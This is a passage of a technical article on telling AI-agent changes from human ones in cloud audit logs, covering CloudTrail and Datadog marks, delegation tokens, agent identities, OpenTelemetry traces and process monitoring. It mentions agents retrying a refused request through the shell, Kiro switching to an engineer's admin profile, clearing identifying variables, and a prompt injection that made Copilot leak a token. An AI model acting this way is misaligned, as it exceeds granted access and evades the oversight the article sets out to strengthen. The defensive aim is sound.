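Alert rules in Datadog, a monitoring service, are configuration too, and an agent that raises an alert threshold can hide an outage without touching a server. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes a field for the actor's mode. The value "interactive" means a user was present and approved the action, and "autonomous" means the agent acted on a system trigger with no user involved. If an agent works on someone's behalf, delegator fields identify that person. Unlike most agent marks, the mode helps establish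 whether a user authorized the action, as well as which program acted.

Datadog is also unusually open about the gaps, and publishes a table of what its marks cover:

- Most actions by Bits SRE, its agent for investigating faults, have the mode and delegator fields, but some tool calls and investigation steps don't.
- Bits Chat's actions have the fields when the user works on the full chat page, and lack them when the user opens the small chat panel with a keyboard shortcut.
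- Bits Security Analyst's actions have the "autonomous" mode and no delegator, since no person takes part.
- Agents that customers make with Datadog's Bits Agent Builder don't have the fields yet.
- Any action that goes through Datadog's MCP server has a separate field, is_mcp_call, which also leads to other events from the same MCP session.
- Datadog can't distinguish third-party agents, or agents that customers built themselves, from ordinary use of its access keys and tokens.

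The last entry covers a large group, which would include the engineer's coding agent if it called Datadog's interface with the engineer's key. If the agent went through Datadog's MCP server instead, its requests would be marked, much as on AWS. On both services, whether a request is marked depends almost entirely on the route it takes.

The platforms also differ in whether the main field identifies the engineer or the agent, which changes what a search for an engineer's activity returns. AWS keeps the engineer's role as the principal when its MCP server forwards a request, so the search returns the agent's changes along with the engineer's. Datadog puts the agent in the user field and the engineer in the delegator field, so a search by the engineer's user ID returns only what the engineer did directly. GitLab's default is similar to Datadog's. A team that combines these logs in one system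 has to search both kinds of field, or it will count an agent's AWS changes as the engineer's and not know who started the agent's Datadog changes.

### The open port on each route

The table shows the port 5432 rule on each of the four routes from the agent to the firewall, and it splits the MCP route by who runs the server.

| Route | Principal in the record of the change | Agent mark in that record | Other places to find a mark |
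|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server run by AWS | Engineer's role | Server's name in invokedBy, source address and user agent | The tool-call record, if the customer logs data events |
| MCP server run by the company | Role that the server assumes, or the engineer's role | None | Tags in the record of the assumed role, if the owner added them |
| Shell command | Engineer's role | User-agent text, if the agent adds any | None in CloudTrail |
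| Pull request | Pipeline's role | None | GitHub or GitLab, if the platform recognized the agent |
| Triggered function | Function's role | None | The call that started the function, if it went through AWS's MCP server and the customer logs data events |

Only one row has a mark in the change record that the caller can't forge. Shell commands bypass AWS's keys, as AWS warns. If a policy blocks firewall changes through the MCP server, an agent might respond to the refusal by trying the command line. CloudTrail would then contain a refused request with the mark and, perhaps a few seconds later, the same request succeeding without it. This pair would be a good clue that an agent made the second request.

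When a change is made through a pull request and the pipeline obtained its role by presenting a token from an outside identity provider, AWS records the provider and the IDs the provider reported. An investigator can use these to find the pipeline and then the merged edit, which GitHub or GitLab may have marked as coming from an agent.

Pico's article is about triggered functions. Pico imagines a company that forbids file deletion through MCP servers but allows agents to start a cleanup function through them. When an agent starts the function, the function deletes a file under its own role, and the ban has no effect because the deletion doesn't carry the MCP keys. Pico argues that the same thing happens with any service that runs a customer's code under a separate role, including build systems and scheduled data jobs.

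AWS's documentation supports this, although it doesn't discuss a function that an agent started. AWS's *Forward access sessions* describes the mechanism that the keys depend on. When one AWS service needs another to finish a job, it can pass along the original caller's identity, permissions and session attributes, and the second service checks that caller's permissions. AWS defines aws:ViaAWSMCPService as a sign that an MCP server forwarded a request this way. A Lambda function that opens a port makes a new request with its own role's credentials instead of forwarding a session, so the definition doesn't apply. AWS says explicitly that a closely related key, aws:CalledVia, which lists the services that a request passed through, is absent when a service uses a service role.

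As Pico also notes, the call that started the function carries the mark, so "the mark is gone" is too strong for an investigation. The record of the firewall change can contain a field, inScopeOf, that identifies the function to which AWS issued the credentials. With data events turned on for Lambda, an investigator can trace the open port to the function, and the function to a marked call made a moment earlier. Pico is right that a company that wants to prevent the change needs a matching restriction on the function's own role, because a rule that tests for the MCP keys can't affect that role.

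An agent could ask CloudFormation, a service that creates resources from a template, to add the firewall rule. CloudFormation can forward the engineer's session, so the principal would still be the engineer's role. But CloudFormation would make the final request, so a search for the MCP server's name in invokedBy would probably miss the record. The key aws:CalledVia can hold an ordered list of services, but aws:CalledViaAWSMCP holds a single value, and AWS doesn't document whether that value survives a second forwarding.

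### What a missing mark means

A mark is good evidence that an agent made the change, especially when the platform added the mark. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that a person made the change. Suppose people and agents using the Developer role each make 50 firewall changes in a month, and 60% of the agents' changes carry a mark while none of the people's do. The log then contains 70 unmarked changes, of which agents made 20. An investigator who assumed that a person had made each unmarked change would be wrong 29% of the time.

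The result depends heavily on coverage, which here means the share of agents' changes that carry a mark. At 20% coverage, agents would account for 40 of 90 unmarked changes, or 44%, which is close to the 50% the investigator would have assumed without looking at the marks. At 95%, the figure falls to about 5%, so a missing mark becomes useful evidence that an agent didn't make the change. Datadog's table lists coverage by product and not as a share of changes, so customers couldn't use it to calculate agents' share of unmarked changes. If a team's agents mostly use the command line, coverage for AWS changes may be closer to 20% than to 95%.

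A company can get more of its agents' requests marked by removing the routes that leave them unmarked. AWS recommends taking general-purpose tools such as the shell away from agents that need to reach AWS only through MCP servers. This is practical for an agent that the company hosts with a fixed set of tools, and an unmarked change would then be fair evidence that this agent hadn't sent the request directly. A coding agent on a laptop is harder to confine because running commands is much of its job. As long as it has a shell and the engineer's credentials, an unmarked record under the Developer role is not evidence that a person opened the port.

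## Giving agents their own identities and recording delegation

An agent with its own principal appears in the log under its own name, even when it sends a request from a shell and nothing in the request marks it as coming from an agent. A company can also record delegation, in which a person or system authorizes an agent to act on their behalf, so that the log identifies both the agent and whoever authorized it.

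### The open port under three arrangements

If the agent uses the engineer's credentials, the record of the open port lists Developer/engineer, as it would if the engineer had typed the command.

If the agent has its own account, the record lists a name like agent-role-repair but may not identify the engineer. In an example from Ellin's *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (2026), a user asks an agent to list storage buckets, and CloudTrail records the request under a name like "agentcore-bot" without identifying the user. An agent's account may also have more permissions than the person instructing it, so an intern with no access to the firewall could ask the agent to open the port. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, has written that an agent working for an employee should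 have no more permissions than that employee.

The agent can instead have its own identity and a token naming the engineer it acts for. AWS recommends that agents working on behalf of users do this, carrying the user's details in the token and never taking on the user's credentials. The log can then show both the agent and the engineer, provided the platform copies both identities into it.

| Arrangement | Identity in the record of the open port | What the investigator still has to find out |
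|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credentials | Engineer's role | Whether the engineer or an agent acted |
| Separate agent account | Agent's role | Who asked for the change, if anyone |
| Agent identity with a delegation token | Agent and engineer, if the platform logs both | What the engineer asked for and whether the engineer approved this rule |

A simpler setup can also put both the agent's and the engineer's names in the log. *HowTo give Kiro safe access to your AWS environment* describes a role for Kiro that the engineer assumes through the company's single sign-on. CloudTrail then shows a role such as KiroReadOnly, with the engineer's username as the session name. But the engineer can also use the role by hand, so the record doesn't prove that Kiro made the change.

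### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another on a person's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth to let a program trade one token for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates an engineer, the service that receives the token can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the agent is acting for the engineer.

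For the firewall change, a delegation exchange would work like this:

1. The engineer signs in, and the authorization server (the program that issues tokens) returns a token that identifies the engineer. The token can include a "may_act" claim, which lists the agent as someone allowed to act for the engineer.
2. The agent's software sends the server the engineer's token as the subject_token and the agent's own token as the actor_token. It also states which service it wants to call and what permissions it needs.
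3. The server checks both tokens and can compare the agent's identity with the may_act claim.
4. The server issues a new token for that service, with the engineer as the subject and the agent as the actor.
5. The agent presents the new token to the service, which can log both identities.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://network-tools.example.com",
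  "exp": 1794497100,
  "scope": "firewall.write",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent" }
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the issuer, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token. The token expires at 15:25 UTC on November 12, 2026, about an hour after the port opened. The "sub" claim identifies the engineer, and "act" identifies the agent. Servers typically sign such tokens, so the service can detect if the agent swaps in another name.

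A company that adopts RFC 8693 doesn't automatically get this record, because the actor_token is optional. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange without one can only produce impersonation, so the log would again show only the engineer. Even with both tokens, the server decides whether to include both identities in the new token. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the engineer's token at 14:20, the agent's token may keep working until 15:25 unless the company has built a way to cancel it too.

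The token doesn't reach AWS's firewall in this form, because that part of the control plane accepts AWS credentials, not OAuth tokens. In a worked example from AWS, its agent-hosting service, AgentCore, issues the agent a token that binds the user's identity to the agent's. To reach Salesforce, an outside service, AgentCore performs an RFC 8693 token exchange. Inside AWS, the agent uses its own role for some requests and credentials with session tags for others. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) likewise describes tokens for "outbound" resources. So Salesforce could receive both identities in one token, but the record of a firewall change in AWS depends on what the company copied into the AWS session.

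### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the repair agent passes the firewall work to a specialized network agent. The network agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the chain grows by a level:

```
"sub": "engineer@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "network-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent" }
}
```

The outermost "act" claim identifies the agent acting now, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. RFC 8693 requires a service to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as informational. A service that follows the standard therefore doesn't need the repair agent's name to decide whether to open the port, and has little reason to log it.

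The chain can lose links in several ways:

- The authorization server may leave out the earlier actors when it issues the new token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 permits a nested chain but has no common rules for extending, preserving or checking one over several exchanges.
- The network agent may send no actor_token, which produces an impersonation token.
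- The network agent may skip the exchange and use its own account, in which case the engineer disappears as well.
- The service may have only one field for the actor in its log.

*AI Identity* (2026) traces the problem to OAuth's original design, which assumes that a person is present to consent and that access passes from one program directly to one service. It also says that industry guidance and a project at the US standards agency NIST both identify the lack of a standard chain format as a barrier to adoption by large companies.

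Several groups have drafted such formats. Prasad and colleagues would give each piece of work an identifier that stays the same through every token exchange, so an investigator could link the tokens even when a service sees only the latest agent. A company could show each service the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor. In the stricter versions, each agent signs evidence of its own step, so the record doesn't depend entirely on trusting the authorization server. The draft doesn't represent branching within a single token, so if the repair agent started five agents at once, an auditor would have to reconstruct the branches from separate tokens.

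IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) focuses on preserving what the user originally authorized while limiting what each later agent may do. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses inconsistencies in how different kinds of token represent an actor. All three documents are working drafts that expire within six months unless renewed, so a company building a delegation chain today has to choose its own format and will probably have to change it later.

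### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra and Google Cloud

Microsoft Entra ID, a directory and sign-in service, has a separate kind of identity for agents. A "blueprint" is the template for a kind of agent, and an "agent identity" is one instance of it. An agent can also have its own user account, which lets it act as a user. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent gets a token to act for a person. The person signs in, and the client program passes the resulting token to the blueprint. The blueprint then proves its identity to Entra and receives a second token for the exchange.

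The claims in the final token depend on how the agent is working:

| How the agent works | Subject (oid) | Subject type (idtyp) | Application ID (azp or appid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of the engineer | The engineer | user | The agent |
| On its own | The agent | app | The agent |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | user | The agent |

A service that logs only the subject and its type will record a "user" in two of these three cases. To identify the agent, it also needs to log the application ID or the xms_act_fct claim, which describes the actor. According to Microsoft, the value 11 in that claim means an agent identity and is present in all three cases. The claim can hold several values, such as "3 9 11" in Microsoft's sample token, so a rule that requires the whole claim to equal "11" would miss the agent.

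Entra records the agent's identity in the application ID, whereas the RFC 8693 example records it in the "act" claim. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats both as valid. A company that uses both kinds of token has to map the two fields to each other before it can search for one agent everywhere.

Entra's audit log covers changes to the directory, such as new accounts and applications. Each event has an agentType for the identity that started or performed the operation, which is "notAgentic" for ordinary users and programs. This value is more explicit than a missing mark, but it describes the account rather than what was using it, so an agent with a borrowed login is also "notAgentic". Microsoft added the value for agents' user accounts, agentIDuser, to an expandable list, and a script reading the log receives it only if its request includes a particular header.

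Entra's sign-in logs have a filter called "Is Agent", but agents' sign-ins can appear in any of four log types. If the agent opened a port in Microsoft Azure, Azure's activity log would record the change. The investigator would use the Entra sign-in to find out which agent had obtained the token.

Google Cloud gives each agent on its supported hosting services an identity based on SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs. The identity includes the path of the resource that hosts the agent. Google also issues the agent a certificate that lasts 24 hours and ties the agent's tokens to that certificate, so a stolen token doesn't work elsewhere. According to Google Cloud, other accounts can't impersonate an agent identity, which removes a weakness of the Kiro role.

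According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the logs show both identities when the agent acts on a user's behalf, but only the agent's when it acts on its own authority. Google's overview lists user delegation as the method for outside tools, such as GitHub, and the agent's own identity as the method for Google Cloud services. A hosted agent that opened a firewall port in Google Cloud at the engineer's request would therefore probably appear alone in the log, so a record without a user doesn't prove that the agent started the work itself.

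### Recording what the person authorized

Entra and Google Cloud can record that an agent was working for the engineer, but a name and a permission such as "firewall.write" reveal little about what the engineer asked the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user sign a delegation token. This token refers to the user's ordinary login token and to an agent-ID token, which can describe the agent's abilities and limits. The delegation token sets conditions such as an expiry time, and can also contain a summary of the agent's goal, limits on what the agent may do, and an address where services can record the agent's actions.

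The engineer's signature makes it harder for them to deny having delegated the task. Its reliability depends on how well the signing key is protected, because an agent that can use the key can authorize itself.

South and colleagues propose having a language model translate a plain-language instruction into formal limits, which the user then reviews. They prefer limits on resources to limits on tasks, since ordinary software can enforce a list of permitted files or databases without interpreting natural language. In the example, such a limit might have confined the agent to the database's security group. It would still have allowed 0.0.0.0/0, because the mistake was in the address range, not the choice of security group. To prevent it, the engineer would have had to think of restricting the range beforehand. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work.

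Another way to record authority is to ask the engineer at the moment of the change. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes a method in which the agent's software requests permission, the user gets a prompt on a phone, and the agent receives a token only if the user approves. Auth0, which sells identity software, logs the request and the answer, so an investigator could see whether the engineer approved the work. The approval would be much stronger evidence if the prompt had shown the port and the address range. South and colleagues warn that people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without reading, so this method suits rare and risky changes better than routine ones.

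Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, place these problems in a wider scheme for managing machine identities. They list 37 types of risk in eight groups, then six areas that a company should govern:

- the life of an identity from creation to removal
- how the identity proves itself
- what it may access
- who is accountable for its actions
- the integrity of suppliers
- conflicts between countries' laws

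They treat every handover between agents as a possible gap in accountability, because agents pass instructions and credentials along chains that companies rarely verify. Their glossary includes a model that would record each handover as a separate, verifiable relationship.

The scheme is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often agents cause harm. A faulty update to security software caused the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, with no AI agent involved, but Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute $5.4 to $10 billion in losses from it to "a single ungoverned automated agent". Their estimate that machine identities outnumber people by more than 80 to 1 also includes service accounts and access tokens of every kind.

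### Where separate identities fall short

A restricted role limits an agent only while the agent uses it. On a laptop with several AWS profiles (saved settings for reaching different accounts and roles), the AWS_PROFILE variable sets only the default. *HowTo give Kiro safe access to your AWS environment* warns that Kiro can still add "--profile prod-admin" to a command and use the engineer's administrator role to delete servers. According to the guide, Kiro also tends to look for another way to get access when AWS refuses a request. An investigator who searched only for changes made under the agent's role would miss any that Kiro made under the engineer's role.

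The guide's remedy is to start Kiro with environment variables that point the AWS program to a separate configuration file containing only Kiro's profiles. An agent with a shell can still change those variables for a single command or read the original file directly, so the guide overstates the protection when it says the agent "physically cannot see" the engineer's other accounts. Running the agent under a different operating-system user, or on a machine that doesn't hold the other credentials, protects them better.

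Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, proposes another way to attribute commands run on laptops. It uses a recently extended AWS feature that can carry claims from a company's login provider into CloudTrail. The provider would add claims to the token showing whether it is for a person or an agent, which agent it is, and which session. The distinction is easy to make because agents label the commands they start. Claude Code sets a variable called CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID, and OpenAI's Codex sets CODEX_THREAD_ID. The records of an engineer's command and an agent's would then differ.

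Like user-agent text, this depends on the agent's cooperation. An agent that cleared the variable, or used a key saved on the laptop, would still look like the engineer.

Runs of the repair agent that share agent-role-repair are also hard to tell apart in the log. A company can partly fix this by having the hosting software, not the agent, put a session ID in the AWS session name. AWS has also begun previewing identities that distinguish agents under the same role, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. The service that runs each agent supplies evidence of the agent's identity, and CloudTrail can attribute requests to that agent. The preview covers agents on AgentCore and AWS's Kubernetes service, but not those on laptops. Even a unique identity may cover many tasks if one program runs all day.

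Giving every run its own identity would make attribution more precise but would give teams far more identities to manage. A team that starts 200 runs a day would create 6,000 identities in a 30-day month, and more if each run started sub-agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS intends to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. It also cites a survey by SANS, a security training organization, in which 76% of organizations reported sharp growth in non-human identities.

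Short-lived credentials help because they stop working without anyone deleting them. In AWS's preview, one kind of credential lasts at most an hour and another lasts 12 hours by default (林, 2026, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*). But permissions can outlast the agent. On Google Cloud, the rules that granted a deleted agent access remain until someone removes them. A replacement with the same name and code gets a new principal, so a search for the old one will miss everything the replacement does. Entra's blueprints make replacements easier to trace, since each agent identity in the audit log can lead back to a blueprint that its replacements may share.

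### What each arrangement costs to run

Letting an agent use an engineer's credentials requires no extra setup, which probably explains much of the practice's popularity. But it makes it harder to work out later whether the agent or the engineer opened a port, and the company can't shut off the agent's access without also shutting off the engineer's.

Separate accounts require staff to choose permissions for each type of agent, review them and remove old ones. A company with 15 types of agent in four AWS accounts could need 60 roles. Google Cloud reduces the work by letting a company grant basic permissions to all agents in a project at once, so staff only have to set sensitive permissions individually. But they have to repeat those individual grants whenever a new deployment replaces an agent.

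Delegation adds the most work. The company needs a register of agents and a server that can exchange tokens, and each service has to read and log both identities. Each token is usually for one service, so an agent that uses six services may need six exchanges, although it can reuse each token until it expires.

Cloud companies are taking over some of this work. AWS is offering its new agent identities for free during the preview. Its IAM Credential Broker, which obtains tokens for outside services, is also free for now, according to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*. The user approves access once, and the broker renews the tokens in the background. This saves developers from writing the same login code for every service. However, the approval could be weeks old when the agent makes a change, so it is weak evidence that the user wanted that change.

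Managing agent identities takes even more work when agents operate on several platforms. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that large companies will need to govern agents across different clouds and applications as one environment, and that the industry hasn't fully solved this. Until it does, a company whose agents use AWS, Azure and Google Cloud has to maintain three kinds of agent identity and keep its own list of which identities belong to the same agent.

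## Records made by the agent's software and by the machine it runs on

A control plane's log begins when a request arrives, so it leaves out the engineer's instruction and the steps that led to the change. The software that runs the agent can record each model call and tool call as it happens. The operating system can record which programs the agent started, even if the agent's software doesn't report them.

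### Traces and spans

Agent software often records its work as a trace, a linked set of records that follows one task through several programs. Each record, called a span, covers one piece of work, such as a call to a model. A span has a name, a start time, a duration and a list of attributes, which are named values. It also holds the identifiers of the trace and of its parent, the span that started it. Monitoring software uses these identifiers to draw the task as a tree.

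Many agents produce traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces, logs and metrics. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) marks the project as ready for widespread production use. OpenTelemetry also publishes "semantic conventions", which are lists of agreed names that let one search work on data from different products. Work on conventions for generative AI began in April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from a company that makes a database for such data. Four kinds of span matter most for configuration changes:

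| Span | Work it covers | Attributes that help with attribution |
|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent | One run of an agent | Agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID |
| chat | One call to the model | Model's name; messages, if turned on |
| execute_tool | One tool call | Tool's name; arguments and result, if turned on |
| tools/call | One MCP tool call, as the client or the server records it | Tool's name; MCP session ID |

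OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two attributes on every agent span, the operation's name and the model provider. It requires the agent's ID and the conversation ID only when the software has them. Software can therefore follow the conventions without identifying the agent.

### The open port as a trace

If the agent opened port 5432 with a shell command, the trace might look like this, with the start time and duration of each span:

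```
invoke_agent repair-agent        14:26:51.310   61.4 s
├─ chat example-model            14:26:51.342    6.1 s
├─ execute_tool shell            14:26:57.480    1.9 s
├─ chat example-model            14:26:59.402    8.2 s
├─ execute_tool shell            14:27:43.905    1.6 s
└─ chat example-model            14:27:45.540    7.1 s
```

The first tool call lists the firewall's rules, and the second opens the port. With every optional attribute turned on, the top span and the second tool call would include these lines, shown here in simplified form:

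```
invoke_agent repair-agent
  gen_ai.agent.name          = repair-agent
  gen_ai.conversation.id     = conv_81c2f0
  gen_ai.input.messages      = "Find out why the reporting tool can't
                                connect to the production database."

execute_tool shell
  gen_ai.tool.name           = shell
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress
                               --group-id sg-0f3a9c71d2be45680
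                               --protocol tcp --port 5432
                               --cidr 0.0.0.0/0
```

Unlike CloudTrail, this record links the engineer's request about a broken connection to the command that exposed the database, and it shows that an agent ran the command.

Default settings would omit the most useful lines. OpenTelemetry makes the messages optional because they are likely to contain sensitive information, and Greptime notes that software should record a tool's arguments and results only where privacy rules permit. Without those lines, an investigator would see that repair-agent used a tool named "shell" for 1.6 seconds, but not that it changed a firewall.

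The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) advises teams that are starting to monitor agents to record tool arguments from the first day, with sensitive fields removed, and to capture full prompts only for sampled runs, failed runs or debugging. The trace would then include the command that opened the port, since a port number and an address range are not secrets. But because that run succeeded, the trace would not include the engineer's instruction unless the run happened to be sampled.

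The trace also has a gap of about 36 seconds between the second model call and the command. The engineer may have been reading an approval prompt, or the laptop may have been busy. Kovrr checked all 67 attributes in the conventions for generative AI and MCP and found none for approval, consent or any other human decision. To know whether the engineer approved the command, a company has to add its own field. AAIF includes approval status in the basic set it recommends.

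### Following a call into another program

A trace can continue in another program only if the first program passes on the trace's identifier. Web programs pass it in a header named traceparent, which also contains the identifier of the calling span. Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages can travel without web headers, so a host and a server often produced two unconnected traces. The protocol now has a place for this information in each message, a field named `_meta`, and its July 2026 release standardized the names of the keys. Some libraries already support this, including the one documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026).

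When both sides cooperate, the MCP route produces a trace with the server's span beneath the client's:

```
invoke_agent repair-agent
├─ chat example-model
├─ tools/call call_aws           recorded by the agent's software
│  └─ tools/call call_aws        recorded by the MCP server
└─ chat example-model
```

A company that runs its own MCP server can collect both the client's and the server's tools/call spans. If AWS runs the server, the company gets the server's span only if AWS exports it. The conventions also have an attribute for the MCP session ID, but the protocol no longer has a session header, so the trace or conversation ID is a safer way to group calls.

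For shell commands, OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* describes how a program can pass the trace's identifiers through environment variables to a program it starts. It warns against putting anything sensitive in these variables, because other programs and users on the machine may be able to read them. The trace ID would still not reach the audit record of the firewall change, because CloudTrail has no field for it, so an investigator has to match the span to that record by other details.

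### Names that may still change

The conventions for generative AI are much less settled than the rest of OpenTelemetry. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still marked them as "Development", and had not officially released them as of August 21. In the version that Kovrr examined, all 188 stability labels read "development", and 80 of the repository's 614 edits were less than 60 days old.

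Name changes make detection harder because a search for an old name returns nothing. One OpenTelemetry release replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A later one required the tool's name in the title of every `execute_tool` span, which could break an alert that looked for a span called exactly "execute_tool". OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep its old names unless the user opts in to the new ones. This prevents sudden breaks, but a company's agents may use both versions at once.

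Tracing support also varies by agent. AAIF reports that the open-source agent OpenHands has tracing built in, OpenClaw offers it through an official plugin, and Hermes mainly keeps transcripts. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that adding tracing to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

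### Kovrr's test of five coding agents

Kovrr tested how closely real products follow the conventions. It ran five coding agents on the same task over six sessions and sent their output to a live OpenTelemetry collector. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

The share of span attributes that used the standard names ranged from 5% to 100%. One agent recorded its input token count as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and another as `input_tokens`, so a search for the standard name would miss the second. Some agents put the information that matters for security in their logs, not their traces, so a company that collected only traces would miss it.

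The agents' records were better in content than in naming. Four of the five agents recorded the shell command and its output, which an investigator of the open port would need. Four also recorded approvals, but under their own attribute names. Gemini CLI recorded approvals in the most detail, separating those a person gave from those the software granted automatically. Copilot CLI, which followed the conventions most closely, recorded no approvals. A company that kept only the standard attributes would therefore discard the other four agents' evidence of approval.

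Linking an agent's actions to a person was harder. Each product has its own identifier for the user or session, and Kovrr singled out Copilot and Gemini. A company can attribute an action recorded by either product to a person only if it has built a table that matches the product's identifiers to its own accounts. The table has to exist before an incident, because an investigator may be unable to reconstruct it afterwards.

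Kovrr also found two products that did not behave as documented. Copilot CLI was supposed to stop exporting data when the connection was unencrypted, but it sent 407 kilobytes, including prompts, without logging a warning. Claude Cowork was supposed to include prompts by default, but one version of the app included them and another removed them under the same administrator settings. A team that relies on prompts as evidence should therefore run a test session and check what data arrives.

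Kovrr's main recommendation is to join agents' records to other logs, and it sells a platform that does this. The test was also small, and no agent in it tried to avoid being recorded. The test is good evidence that products differ but weaker evidence about any one product, because an update may change what an agent sends.

### What the agent's software can leave out

When an agent opens the port with the AWS program, the program prints the control plane's reply, including the new rule's identifier, and an agent that records output will keep a copy. Kovrr's view that an agent's telemetry records what the agent attempted, not whether the attempt worked, is therefore slightly too strong for this case. But the copy is only as reliable as the software that made it, and it can't show whether the rule was still in place an hour later.

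A more common gap occurs when the record of a tool call doesn't show what the call did. If the agent writes a script named fix.sh and runs it, the record of the second tool call may contain only "bash fix.sh", which doesn't show what the script changed, such as which ports it opened. Kovrr gives an example from February 2026, when Orca Security disclosed that a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue could make Copilot check out a specially prepared pull request and leak an access token. In Copilot's own record, the step looked like any other checkout.

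Ordinary code around the model creates the spans, so an inaccurate description from the model doesn't alter them. AAIF recommends summarizing a run from the trace, not from the model's account. If that account includes "restored connectivity" and the span contains 0.0.0.0/0, the span is the better evidence of what the model did. The model's stated reasoning can suggest why it chose that range but doesn't prove it.

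### An agent with a built-in audit trail

Products that host the agent can record more of this by default. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can run commands to repair them. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event that the agent automatically sends to the customer's monitoring account. Four of them would matter most if this agent had opened the port:

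- AgentToolExecution records each tool call, with its input and output.
- AgentAzCliExecution records commands run with Azure's command-line program.
- ApprovalDecision records whether the user approved or rejected a proposed action.
- IncidentActivitySnapshot records how the agent handled an incident, including whether it worked autonomously or under review.

Every event has a trace ID, a conversation thread ID and an agent ID. An investigator can list all the events in a thread chronologically and see the approval next to the command. Each tool call has a start event and an end event with the same call ID, so a start with no matching end suggests that something interrupted the call.

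Microsoft describes the trail as running from the user's message to the agent's response, but its documentation doesn't describe any of the nine event types as holding the user's message. It also doesn't list the fields of the approval event, so a customer should check whether that event contains the exact command.

A complete record would also cover how the agent divided its task, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. In its guidance on secure agents, Google asks for intermediate reasoning only "where feasible" and warns that logs with sensitive inputs need separate protection. For the open port, a rejected plan would be the most valuable of these details. If the agent considered admitting only the reporting tool's address and then chose to admit every address, the cause lies in the agent's choice. If it never looked up the tool's address, the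 cause may be a missing permission or a vague instruction.

### Process ancestry

The operating system offers a way to tell the engineer from the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's software. Every running program, or process, has a parent that started it. When the engineer types the AWS command, its parent is the shell in the engineer's terminal. When the agent runs the same command, the chain of parents leads back to the agent:

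```
The engineer types the command     The agent runs the command

terminal                           terminal
└─ zsh                             └─ zsh
   └─ aws ec2 authorize-...           └─ coding agent

└─ bash

└─ aws ec2 authorize-...
```

CloudTrail's records of the two commands could be identical, but the process records differ, even if the agent has sent no telemetry and has cleared every variable that would identify it. They usually also contain the full command, including the port and the address range.

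The chain of parent processes can break when a process starts a second one and exits, which leaves the second without its original parent. Monitoring tools that check the list of running processes every few seconds may also miss a command that takes less than a second. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes both as ways for an agent's actions to escape notice. Recording each process as it starts catches the short commands. It also reduces the problem of broken chains, because the monitor records the parent before it exits.

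### Capturing events in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs have to go through it to start other programs, open files or use the network. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator attach small monitoring programs to the kernel. The kernel checks each one before loading it and rejects any that might run forever or use memory unsafely. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared several ways of recording kernel activity and found that only eBPF fully met its standards for efficiency, visibility and safety. How well an eBPF monitor works across Linux versions depends on which parts of the kernel it attaches to.

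eBPF is mature enough for ordinary monitoring. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF tool, which produces traces and metrics from running Linux programs without changing their source code. These mostly cover request rates, errors and delays, so attributing a change to an agent requires a more specialized tool.

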